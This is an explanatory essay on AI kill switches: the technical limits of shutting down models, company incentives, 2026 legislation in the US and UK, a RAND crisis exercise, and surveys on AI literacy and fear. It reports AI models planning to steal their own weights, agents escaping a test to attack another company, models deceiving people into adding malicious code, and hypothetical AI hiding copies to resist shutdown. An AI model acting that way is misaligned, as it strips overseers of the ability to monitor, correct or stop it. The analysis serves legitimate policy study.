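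A blackout is still possible despite these findings. Grid operators have the equipment to cut off whole neighborhoods and do so when supplies run short. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilization were at stake. Their warning is about less extreme emergencies, in which a utility's lawyers would have time to ask which law allowed it to cut off a paying customer. They examined only the United States.

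An important caveat is that the paper covers only AI agents that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. According to the paper, some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. "Almost any device" probably fits an agent's program and notes better than a large model, which needs a large server wherever it goes. But an agent whose program has moved can keep running if it can still reach a model, so the caveat matters even for agents that rely on very large models.

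### Whether anyone would want to

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins by arguing that today's AIs run in corporate data centers and companies don't like to turn off their sources of revenue. When companies saw models planning to steal their own weights in tests, they kept the models online and explained each case away, for example by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was too artificial.

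Vermeer is much less pessimistic about local cutoffs but agrees about the incentives. A company that shuts down its AI loses money and customers while its competitors carry on, so it has reasons to hesitate even if the switch is simple to build.

The events of June 2026 give this argument some support. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the government first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and may have been right, but a company that believes its model is safe is just as unlikely to switch it off as one that cares only about money. OpenAI did deactivate its unreleased model after the Hugging Face attack, so companies sometimes act when the harm is undeniable.

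False alarms make it harder to decide whether to stop an agent. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them. Staff would see 100 false alarms a day, and after a few weeks they might well expect the next alarm to be false too. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is useful because the agent gets paused if staff can't decide.

The institute also expects an AI smarter than people to hide its plans until shutting it down no longer works, perhaps because it is already running on computers that nobody will turn off. Colgan and colleagues make a similar point about capable systems that deceive their operators. The size of large models makes this harder, since a hidden copy would need a suitable server and electricity, but it remains possible because many such servers exist and some are poorly secured. Anyone who thinks AI will never become that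 capable can reject the argument, but the ability to unplug a computer does not refute it.

A system can become hard to switch off without any wish to survive. Several properties have this effect, in AI and in other things:

- It becomes powerful faster than people can react, like a fire in dry grass.
- Nobody can see the harm until late, as with asbestos.
- It has no single part whose failure would stop the whole thing.
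- Other things that people value depend on it, as with a bank that is too big to fail.
- It has defenses, which can include lawyers and good publicity as well as weapons.
- It spreads, like an invasive species.

Engineers deliberately give AI services the third property by running copies of a model in several buildings. An outsider who cut off one building would therefore not stop the service, although the company itself could still shut all of it down.

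People's dependence on AI is probably the biggest obstacle to shutting down a dangerous system today. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, when it launched GPT-5. Users who had grown fond of GPT-4o protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. Nobody had suggested that GPT-4o was about to cause a catastrophe, but the episode shows how quickly people will defend a system they are attached to.

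Governments can also come to depend on AI data centers. In June 2026, the Justice Department sided with xAI in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power one of the company's data centers. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Defense Department called the site critical to national security. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the government argued that limiting the site's electricity would undercut capabilities that had helped American forces strike thousands of targets in the war with Iran. If a dangerous AI were running there, officials who wanted to cut its power would first have to argue with others in their own government.

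### Whether "switch" is the right word

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that the metaphor of a single kill switch is "reductive" because AI involves a complex web of connected technologies. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of an "ecosystem of actions" that can stop a system, isolate it, or let it fail safely. These actions depend on companies deciding in advance what they will do, and Kahana says that companies without the right policies "have no prayer".

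Baker is right about AI as a whole, but the "kill switch" metaphor works fairly well for one company's closed model. On June 12, a single decision at Anthropic stopped two models for users worldwide. The metaphor becomes misleading when people assume the same thing would work on an open-weight model, or on all AI at once.

In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (2026), the writer Ben Rosenfeld recommends mechanical circuit breakers with no internet connection, which would trip automatically in an emergency and cut power to the internet as well as AI. Putting the breakers out of software's reach is sensible, but they would have to sit between the backup power and the servers, because tripping a breaker on the grid connection would only start the generators. They would also need something to signal an emergency.

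Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests building the control into each chip. The chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute, say, so nobody would have to reach a hidden machine to switch it off. Axios describes a similar 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, in which chips would need a valid license to operate. The think tank says that existing versions of the technology aren't secure enough against people determined to get around them, and that countries would have to agree to put the technology into all of the most advanced chips.

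A control of this kind would also give the world's AI a central point, which it now lacks. Whoever controlled the message would have enormous power. If its sender had an outage like Cloudflare's, every chip that relied on the message could stop within a minute, including those in hospitals.

Even a perfect switch needs someone to decide when to use it. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it is still dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

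### When the plug works

The answer depends mostly on who holds the weights and whether anyone can find the machines that are running them:

| Situation | Would unplugging it work? |
|---|---|
| A closed model on servers that its developer owns or rents | Yes, probably within hours, once the developer knows about the problem and agrees to act or receives an order |
| A closed model that another company runs under license | Probably, but more slowly if that company doesn't cooperate and the matter goes to court |
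| An open-weight model that one group is using to do harm | Yes for that group, if the authorities can find and reach its machines |
| Every copy of an open-weight model | No |
| A very capable AI with hidden copies in several countries | No, unless people find all the copies or cut them off from the hardware they need |

The serious incidents of summer 2026 that have become public belong in the first row, and they were not limited to Hugging Face. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to trick people into adding malicious code to a software project while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing them. Both models were closed, so their developers could have cut them off as soon as they knew what was happening. Vermeer's confidence in local cutoffs is justified for incidents like these, and better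 monitoring would help more than the ability to shut down more systems.

Nobody has yet seen the situation in the last row, which is the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worries about most. We can't learn much about it from the easy shutdowns so far, because in all of them the people in charge knew which machines to turn off.

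## How the kill switch idea has shaped politics and law

American politicians argued about a kill switch for the internet long before one for AI. In 2009, Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe proposed letting the government "order the disconnection" of certain networks or websites, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010). The power was so unpopular that a later draft of the Senate bill omitted it, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2011).

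In June 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. Journalists and critics soon called it the "internet kill switch" bill, and the name remained in use.

### The Senate bill of 2010

The bill would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency. The owners of certain computer systems would then have had to carry out their emergency plans and any further measures that the government ordered. Lieberman and Collins listed the limits on this power in a fact sheet, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010):

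- It covered only particular systems whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe, such as parts of the power grid or the financial system.
- Orders would last 30 days at a time, and Congress would have to approve anything beyond 120 days in total.
- The president would have to choose the least disruptive measures that could work.
- Owners could propose other measures instead.

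This is a fairly accurate picture of the internet, with many systems and many owners. The nickname suggested one switch for all of it.

The critics did have some grounds for concern. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that the president could shut down or restrict traffic on private systems, and none of these limits clearly ruled that out for a single system.

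The president also already had a much broader power. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Route Fifty's *President has had 'kill switch' for communications since 1934* (2010) argued that this was the only real kill switch in the debate. Few people had worried about it in the previous 76 years. Even with the legal right to close every network, the president would still have to get thousands of separately run networks to obey.

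Egypt went offline in January 2011, and Scientific American reported that the shutdown had added to fears about the American bill. On February 1 the three senators called President Mubarak's actions "totally wrong". eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt’s Web ‘Kill Switch’* (2011) covered their statement but introduced them as senators who wanted the president to be able to shut down the internet. The next day the campaign group Free Press (2011) called the bill unacceptable unless it banned a kill switch. It also complained that the bill defined an emergency vaguely and had weak checks on the government. These were better objections because they concerned the bill's text.

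The senators gave in, renaming the bill the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act and adding a clause that barred the president from shutting down the internet. In *Senators Seek Ban on Internet 'Kill Switch'*, Horbrook (2011) quotes Collins, a sponsor of the bill, as saying that experts doubted whether a shutdown was technically possible in the United States.

Congress passed neither version, so the ban never took effect and the 1934 power is still law. The nickname probably wasn't the only reason they failed, since Congress also disagreed about how far to regulate private companies. But it shifted much of the debate from protecting power stations and banks to a switch that the bill didn't contain.

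### The AI Kill Switch Act

In 2010 the sponsors spent months denying that their bill was a kill switch. In 2026 the sponsors put the words in the title. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. These are its main rules:

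| Question | Rule in the bill |
|---|---|
| Which AI systems does it cover? | Those whose development took computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Which companies? | Those that run such a system, offer it to others as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| What must a company be able to do? | Stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down |
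| Who can order a company to do it? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What if a company refuses? | A fine of up to $20 million a day, and possibly a lawsuit |

Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that companies would have to make sure their systems could be "immediately powered off". The bill requires the ability to "stop inference", or stop running the model, and doesn't mention electricity. A company can stop inference while every server stays on. A company that receives an order must act as soon as practicable and preserve the weights so that investigators can study the model afterwards.

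The bill's text is therefore much more accurate than the slogan. It treats an AI system as a service that a company runs and can slow down, restrict or stop. It also directs the department to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or switching customers to an earlier version. In an opinion article, Lieu describes this as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do", but the bill requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident.

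An order is possible only after a "covered incident", which can take four forms:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from the software that monitors it or could shut it down
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

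Three of these can happen before anyone gets hurt, so the department could sometimes act before a disaster. The last one, pursuing an unintended goal, is very broad. It arguably covers a customer service agent that offers refunds against instructions, a case that would not warrant intervention by Homeland Security.

But the definition leaves out incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test. The attack also involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's critics could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment. A court might accept that argument, but it's odd for the bill to leave the question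 to a court.

The sponsors nevertheless presented the bill as an answer to the attack. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June over their capabilities. The suspension also fits the bill poorly, because the government feared that a person could get around Fable's safeguards, which isn't on the list of covered incidents. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the sponsors had probably written most of it before they heard of the attack, which may explain the mismatch.

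Some of the numbers would also cause trouble:

- **Reporting.** A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The attack on Hugging Face peaked over about three days, so the government could learn of a similar one long after it ended.
- **New models.** The revenue test looks at the previous calendar year. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. If a court applied the test to each model separately, the newest models would often be exempt.
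- **Fines.** A company that earns $500 million a year from a system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million would soon ruin it. A company that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day. It could pay the fine and have $35 million left before its other costs.

The department could fix the second problem, because it would update the definitions every year.

The bill's only provision on open-weight models tells the department to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions. A large company that offers an open-weight model as a service might have to be able to stop its own copy, but a rule of this kind can't affect copies that other people have downloaded. Lieu seems to understand the distinction. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), an August interview, he specifically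 blames "closed-weight models" for the recent hacks.

DW, the German broadcaster, notes that the law would still depend on the cooperation of profit-seeking companies. Conservative commentators worried instead about government power. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warned that the government could shut down AI "on a whim", much as critics had said of the internet in 2010. "On a whim" is an exaggeration, since the secretary has to find that an incident has occurred and then report to Congress. But a company that objects must shut down before it can challenge the order. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can then go to a federal appeals court.

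In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. If Congress doesn't, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### A little gear, a button and a president

In early September, several Anthropic researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity, and politicians began to talk about kill switches far more often. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called for making them mandatory. Anthropic had shown in June that it could switch off its models for all users, so such a rule would mainly require other developers to be able to do the same.

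President Trump thought people already had a way to stop robots. "We always have something to stop them," he said in a remark Axios reported on September 10. "We'll have a little gear. Boom. 'I really don't like that robot.'"

This is a picture of AI as a machine in a room with a person standing next to it. It's reasonable for a factory robot, which usually has an emergency stop button, but it doesn't fit a model that runs as many copies in several buildings, or an agent whose program is on one computer and whose model is on another.

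A few days later Trump described a different kind of switch. According to JC Post's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and said the administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. This is closer to the truth than the gear, because a government order did take Anthropic's two models offline. But the order worked only because one company controlled both models and obeyed.

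Bill Gates objected to the whole discussion, saying in an interview that AIs don't yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that nobody can shut down, and that the debate "shows how nontechnical various people are" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He would rather require companies to monitor their models. The agents in July broke into another company's computers on their own, but OpenAI could have stopped them if it had noticed, so Gates's conclusion about monitoring looks sound for incidents like that one.

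Congress did very little. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to include a way for people to shut their systems down. The Senate blocked it in September. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called action on AI a high priority, while the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted Trump to call everyone together at the White House. Vice President JD Vance found AI companies' requests for regulation suspicious and compared them to a Trojan horse.

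On September 29 Trump announced an accord with the leaders of AI companies. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord includes internal and external reviews of the technology. These reviews could help people find dangerous abilities before a model is released, but they cannot stop a model that is already running.

### The British refusal

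In January 2026, a member of the British House of Lords warned that superintelligent machines "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out" and recommended the film *Ex Machina* (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The robot in that film is locked in a remote house and escapes mainly by winning over a visitor, so the film better illustrates people choosing not to use their control than a machine preventing them from unplugging it.

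Members of both houses of the UK Parliament tried to add an emergency shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Computer Weekly, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed one in the Commons with the support of 11 MPs and Control AI, a group that campaigns for strict regulation. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* describes it as a last-resort power to order the shutdown of a data center or an AI system running in it. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones called for similar powers, which he described as a "vital safety net" against a "runaway system" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

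The UK government rejected a call for an AI kill switch on September 11. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The government's reason, as summarized in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that if Britain blocked a dangerous model, the model would still be available elsewhere, or somebody abroad could develop a similar one.

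Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher well known for warning about AI, had some sympathy with this. *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reports his view that one country's switch would be mostly ineffective unless AI providers and infrastructure owners took part.

The Cabinet Office was right about AI as a whole, but it was responding to the slogan of a kill switch. The amendments would have created a narrower power, over particular data centers and the systems inside them. A British order could stop a dangerous copy of a model running in a data center near London, but not one running in Virginia, which could still attack British hospitals. The power's usefulness therefore depends on how often dangerous copies would be running in Britain, which the government's published reason doesn't address.

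A month later, on October 19, the government proposed an amendment that would help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) appears to describe the same amendment, and says it would let Britain inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The government had rejected a shutdown power because the important models run abroad, and now it wanted the power to inspect models abroad. Both decisions follow from the same, fairly accurate view of where the machines are. Foreign companies might still refuse to let inspectors in.

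American lawmakers have also moved toward monitoring and inspection. Giella describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would direct NIST, the government's standards institute, to write guidelines for tracking AI agents, checking who built them and withdrawing their access. The bill is designed for many agents from many makers running on other people's networks, which is closer to what Hugging Face faced than a single rogue machine is. Its weakness is that an escaped agent is unlikely to carry valid identification. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers outside audits and incident reports, and the debate over it is mainly about whether it should override state laws.

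### A cabinet with nothing to unplug

RAND, the research organization where Vermeer works, has tested how officials might react to an AI emergency. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same two-hour exercise four times, starting in the spring of 2025. The 50 participants played members of the National Security Council who had to advise the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, some very senior, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

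In the first round, unknown attackers have hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing twenty-six people in Los Angeles. In the second round, a week later, the council learns that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

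The players couldn't choose a response until they knew who was responsible. If China was behind the attack, they thought the United States should prepare to stop a Chinese move against Taiwan, but if an AI was, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks, and they couldn't do both. They did find some steps that made sense either way, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that the attackers might have entered.

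In all four exercises, players also asked which systems they could shut down and whether a wide shutdown was possible at all. They wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to take offline before the attackers reached it. With no such list, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general categories of critical infrastructure, which are far too broad to identify specific systems to shut down. They thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down such systems and would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of them foreign.

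When the players talked about pulling the plug, they mostly meant disconnecting the victims' systems. Taking a water company offline might protect it from an attack, but it would leave the AI running. Their ideas for stopping the AI itself ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who helped write the RAND report, published the separate study of such extreme options a month later and found them all poor.

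The exercise suggests that these policymakers did not believe in a single off switch. They more often assumed that someone in the government would have a list, a plan or a tool, then discovered that nobody did. They asked for research into the AI's motives and for secure telephones. They also wanted to know who owned the agents, mainly to decide how to deal with other countries. Knowing the owner also has a more practical use, because a developer that still runs the model can stop it.

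However, RAND's scenario began with the agents already spread through the world's systems, so the players didn't have to work out which machines could run such a capable model, the hardest technical question. The players also weren't a random sample of officials, and two-thirds weren't officials at all. RAND's notes show what they asked for in a crisis designed to be nearly hopeless, not what they would assume about a smaller and more likely incident.

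### False reassurance and needless fear

Misunderstanding how computing infrastructure works could make people too calm about AI danger. Trump's remarks are the clearest example in the politics of 2026. He said that people could always stop a bad robot and, within days, that AI needed no guardrail other than the president. Together, these remarks make the off switch a reason to take no further precautions. But Trump's stated reason for opposing regulation was that regulation would help China, so a better understanding of data centers might not have changed his position.

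The same picture can also lead people to ask for more regulation. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, though some of those voters may imagine a red button and others a team of engineers. The more serious risk of false reassurance might come after such a law passes. People could reasonably assume that an "AI Kill Switch Act" lets the government stop any dangerous AI, but the act would cover only large commercial services.

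Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly. Pollsters ask people how worried they are and whether they want an off switch, but not whether they think one already exists, so researchers can't compare the worries of people who think it does with those of people who don't.

In 2010 and 2011, many Americans feared that their president would be able to switch off the internet, and senators rewrote a bill to calm them. The fear was partly needless, because it exaggerated what anyone could do with a network like the internet, but it also led to some useful questions about vaguely defined emergencies and weak oversight.

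In 2026 it's harder to say which fears are needless. Someone who feared in June that AI agents would escape from a test and attack a company would have been right by mid-July. Someone who thinks an AI can move through a network without running on a server is wrong about the equipment but may still be right that the danger is serious. To show that misunderstanding causes needless fear, researchers would have to find people who became less afraid when they learned how the system works, and show that they had good reason to be less afraid.

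### Whether extinction crowds out everything else

Some critics think the whole subject is a distraction. In 2023 Timnit Gebru and three co-authors criticized the open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harm AI companies were already doing, for instance to workers and to people whom biased software treats unfairly. On this view, working on kill switches leaves a legislature less time to address those existing harms.

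Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its present effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi compared how much the groups worried about each kind of risk.

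The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. People in every group worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. If talk of extinction pushed out other worries, a sample this large should have shown at least some drop in concern about present harms.

Events in 2026 are consistent with this. Quinnipiac's poll results on AI's effect on daily life hardly changed after weeks of warnings about extinction, and the voters who rejected data centers in November had mostly practical objections.

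Still, the experiments can't settle what Gebru and others were arguing about. Reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from reading months of news about the end of the world. More importantly, people can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, but newspapers have limited front-page space and committees can hold only so many hearings. Distraction could therefore happen in the press and in committees even if it never happens in individuals. The voters who expected AI to end humanity and still ranked other issues higher also suggest that how much people worry about an issue is separate from how highly they prioritize it.

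The record in Congress is mixed. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to almost none of the present harms that concern the critics. A biased hiring program, for example, would not meet criteria such as causing ten deaths or hiding from its monitors. But Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and the kill switch bill has taken up little of anyone's time because it has never left committee. A researcher could check whether present harms received less attention after the warnings of September 2026 by counting the hearings, news stories and grants that went to each kind of harm before and after.

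## Whether better understanding changes people's views

In a late 2024 YouGov survey, 36% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs. If people fear AI because they misunderstand the machinery, those who know more about it should be less concerned.

The second figure is less reliable because it comes from fewer people. A smaller group has a larger margin of error:

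margin for a group ≈ margin for the whole sample × √(size of sample ÷ size of group).

If one in ten of the 1,110 respondents claimed to know a great deal, a four-point margin of error for the whole sample would become about 13 points for that group (4 × √10), which is about as large as the 13-point gap itself.

A newer YouGov survey, from February and March 2026, found almost no gap in concern about "a technology" ending the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults. The industry group was also more likely to be unconcerned (51% compared with 45%) and less likely to have no opinion (about 6% compared with 14%). People who have worked in the industry therefore seem more likely to hold a view, but they don't agree on which one. Having worked in technology is a rough measure of knowledge, since the industry employs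 salespeople as well as chip designers.

Use of AI is no better as a measure of understanding. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 46% of everyone. In June 2025, however, 51% of weekly users expected AI to be good for society, compared with 26% of all adults (YouGov, 2025). A person could hold both views. In Searchlight's survey, regular users knew no more than other people about what a chatbot does when it answers.

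### Claimed knowledge and tested knowledge

Pollsters usually let people judge their own knowledge. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared such judgments with test scores. They had 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan rate themselves on 15 statements, such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", and answer 25 multiple-choice questions. One question was about which classroom task calls for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's choice of words more random. Brainstorming new costumes for video game characters calls for a higher temperature than writing a step-by-step guide.

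The correlation between the two scores was low. Some teachers overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. Zhang and colleagues found a group who scored low and also rated themselves low, but only among teachers with no training in AI. Perhaps a little training makes people stop noticing what they don't know, though the teachers who sought training may have been more confident to begin with. Either way, some of the 49% in YouGov's survey who feel well informed probably aren't.

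People who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge were slightly less afraid of AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave 1,000 people a 17-question test and asked them to rate four fears from 1 to 7, including that AI will turn against humans and that it will make people lose the ability to connect with each other. Each additional correct answer was associated with a fear score 0.09 points lower, so someone with 15 correct answers was, on average, about 0.45 points less afraid than someone with 10.

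That difference is small, and the test was about AI in general, so it doesn't show how knowing about data centers or the internet would affect people's views. Knowledge doesn't remove the worry altogether, since even AI researchers gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe.

### Why people who know less want AI more

Tully and colleagues were mainly interested in who wants to use AI. They first asked people to guess, and in four surveys between 64% and 74% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a large European insurance company would have targeted new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

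Both groups guessed wrong. People who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge were less willing to use AI:

| Who took part | What they were asked | Change with five more correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Whether they would let a chatbot write their assignments | 0.25 lower, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | 0.45 lower, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
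| 1,006 Americans, chosen to match the population | Whether they preferred AI or a person for five tasks, such as inventing a recipe | 0.5 lower, on a scale of 1 to 7 |
| 1,099 online workers | The same for 26 tasks, such as hiring and firing | 0.25 lower, on a scale of 1 to 7 |

A comparison of 27 countries similarly found that the public was less keen on AI products where more people worked with AI or had studied it. The link weakened but didn't disappear when Tully and colleagues controlled for income, education and life expectancy.

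The proposed explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who thinks writing a love poem requires feelings will be amazed when a chatbot writes one, while someone who knows that the chatbot predicts words can see how it does so without feelings. People with lower scores did agree more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this accounted for part of their greater willingness to use AI.

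The best evidence for the explanation comes from an experiment with another 1,006 people. Tully and colleagues asked some of them to consider tasks that seem to need human qualities, and in this group the people who knew less were again keener on AI. Among the rest, who considered tasks that don't seem to need such qualities, the people who knew more were keener. A general liking for gadgets wouldn't produce that reversal.

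Careless answers may explain a little of the pattern. In the student study, 42% of participants failed an attention check. Someone who clicks at random gets a low test score and also tends to land in the middle of the scale for using AI, which could look like a link between ignorance and enthusiasm. But the result was still statistically significant without those students, and most of the other studies screened out inattentive people. A bigger limitation is that Tully and colleagues didn't teach participants how AI works, so they can't show that learning this would make people want it less.

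People with low scores were more afraid of AI and thought it less capable, but they wanted to use it more. Willingness to use a chatbot is therefore a poor sign that someone thinks AI is safe.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

The illusion of explanatory depth, people's habit of overrating how well they understand everyday things, may explain why someone can feel sure that engineers could turn off the internet without having any idea how. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002 with a procedure that Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe in these steps:

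1. People learn to use a scale from 1 (shallow understanding) to 7 (deep understanding).
2. They rate how well they understand 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again.

The second ratings were lower, and the drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found the illusion in children and experts too. According to Gaviria and Corredor, graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field, but not everyday ones such as Wi-Fi.

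In 2013 a group of psychologists reported that the procedure could also make people's politics more moderate. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a flat tax and a trading system for carbon emissions. Each person explained in detail how two of the policies would work. Positions ran from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favor), and the researchers measured how extreme each one was by its distance from the middle:

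extremity = |position − 4|.

People's average rating of their own understanding of policies fell from 3.82 to 3.45 after they tried to explain them. Among those who gave their positions both before and after, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28, on a scale where 0 is the middle and 3 is either fierce support or fierce opposition. In a second experiment, people who had to explain a policy became more moderate, while people who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not.

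The finding that explaining a policy makes people's positions more moderate has not been replicated. The idea was attractive because it needs no teacher, since people only have to discover that they can't explain something. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) repeated the experiments with groups of 306, 405 and 343 people, following plans published beforehand. As in the original experiments, participants felt they understood less after explaining, but their positions were just as extreme as before.

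Walker, Zhang and Cheng (*Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, 2024) ran a study of 5,139 people in Hong Kong, using more controversial policies, and found that explaining the policies made positions more extreme. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo (*I Know That I Know Nothing*) tested whether people who lost confidence in their understanding would become less prejudiced against those who disagree with them. Their first experiment, with 296 people, didn't support this.

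Even the drop in felt understanding may have less to do with the topic than it seems. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand something unrelated. Failing to explain how a zipper works, for example, may make people feel less clever in general.

Asking people to explain how an engineer would switch off the internet would probably make them less sure that anyone could. The officials and analysts in RAND's exercise had a similar experience when they asked for a list of systems to shut down and found that none existed. But the failed replications give little reason to expect that people would then change their minds about AI policy.

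Supplying knowledge may work better than exposing ignorance. *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (Stagnaro and Amsalem, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,011 people on gun control, a subject on which Americans' views are known to be hard to change. Some participants, chosen at random, received a large set of facts supporting both sides and a small reward for learning them. They learned facts that went against their own views as well as facts that supported them, and their policy views became more moderate. The effect was still present a month later.

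### What short lessons change

Most lessons about AI are shorter, and researchers usually measure the results straight away. Chen and colleagues' experiment used three short videos about AI. The one on how language models generate text made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they want (5.15 out of 7, compared with 4.70 for people who saw no video). That video had no detectable effect on which mental capacities people thought the model had.

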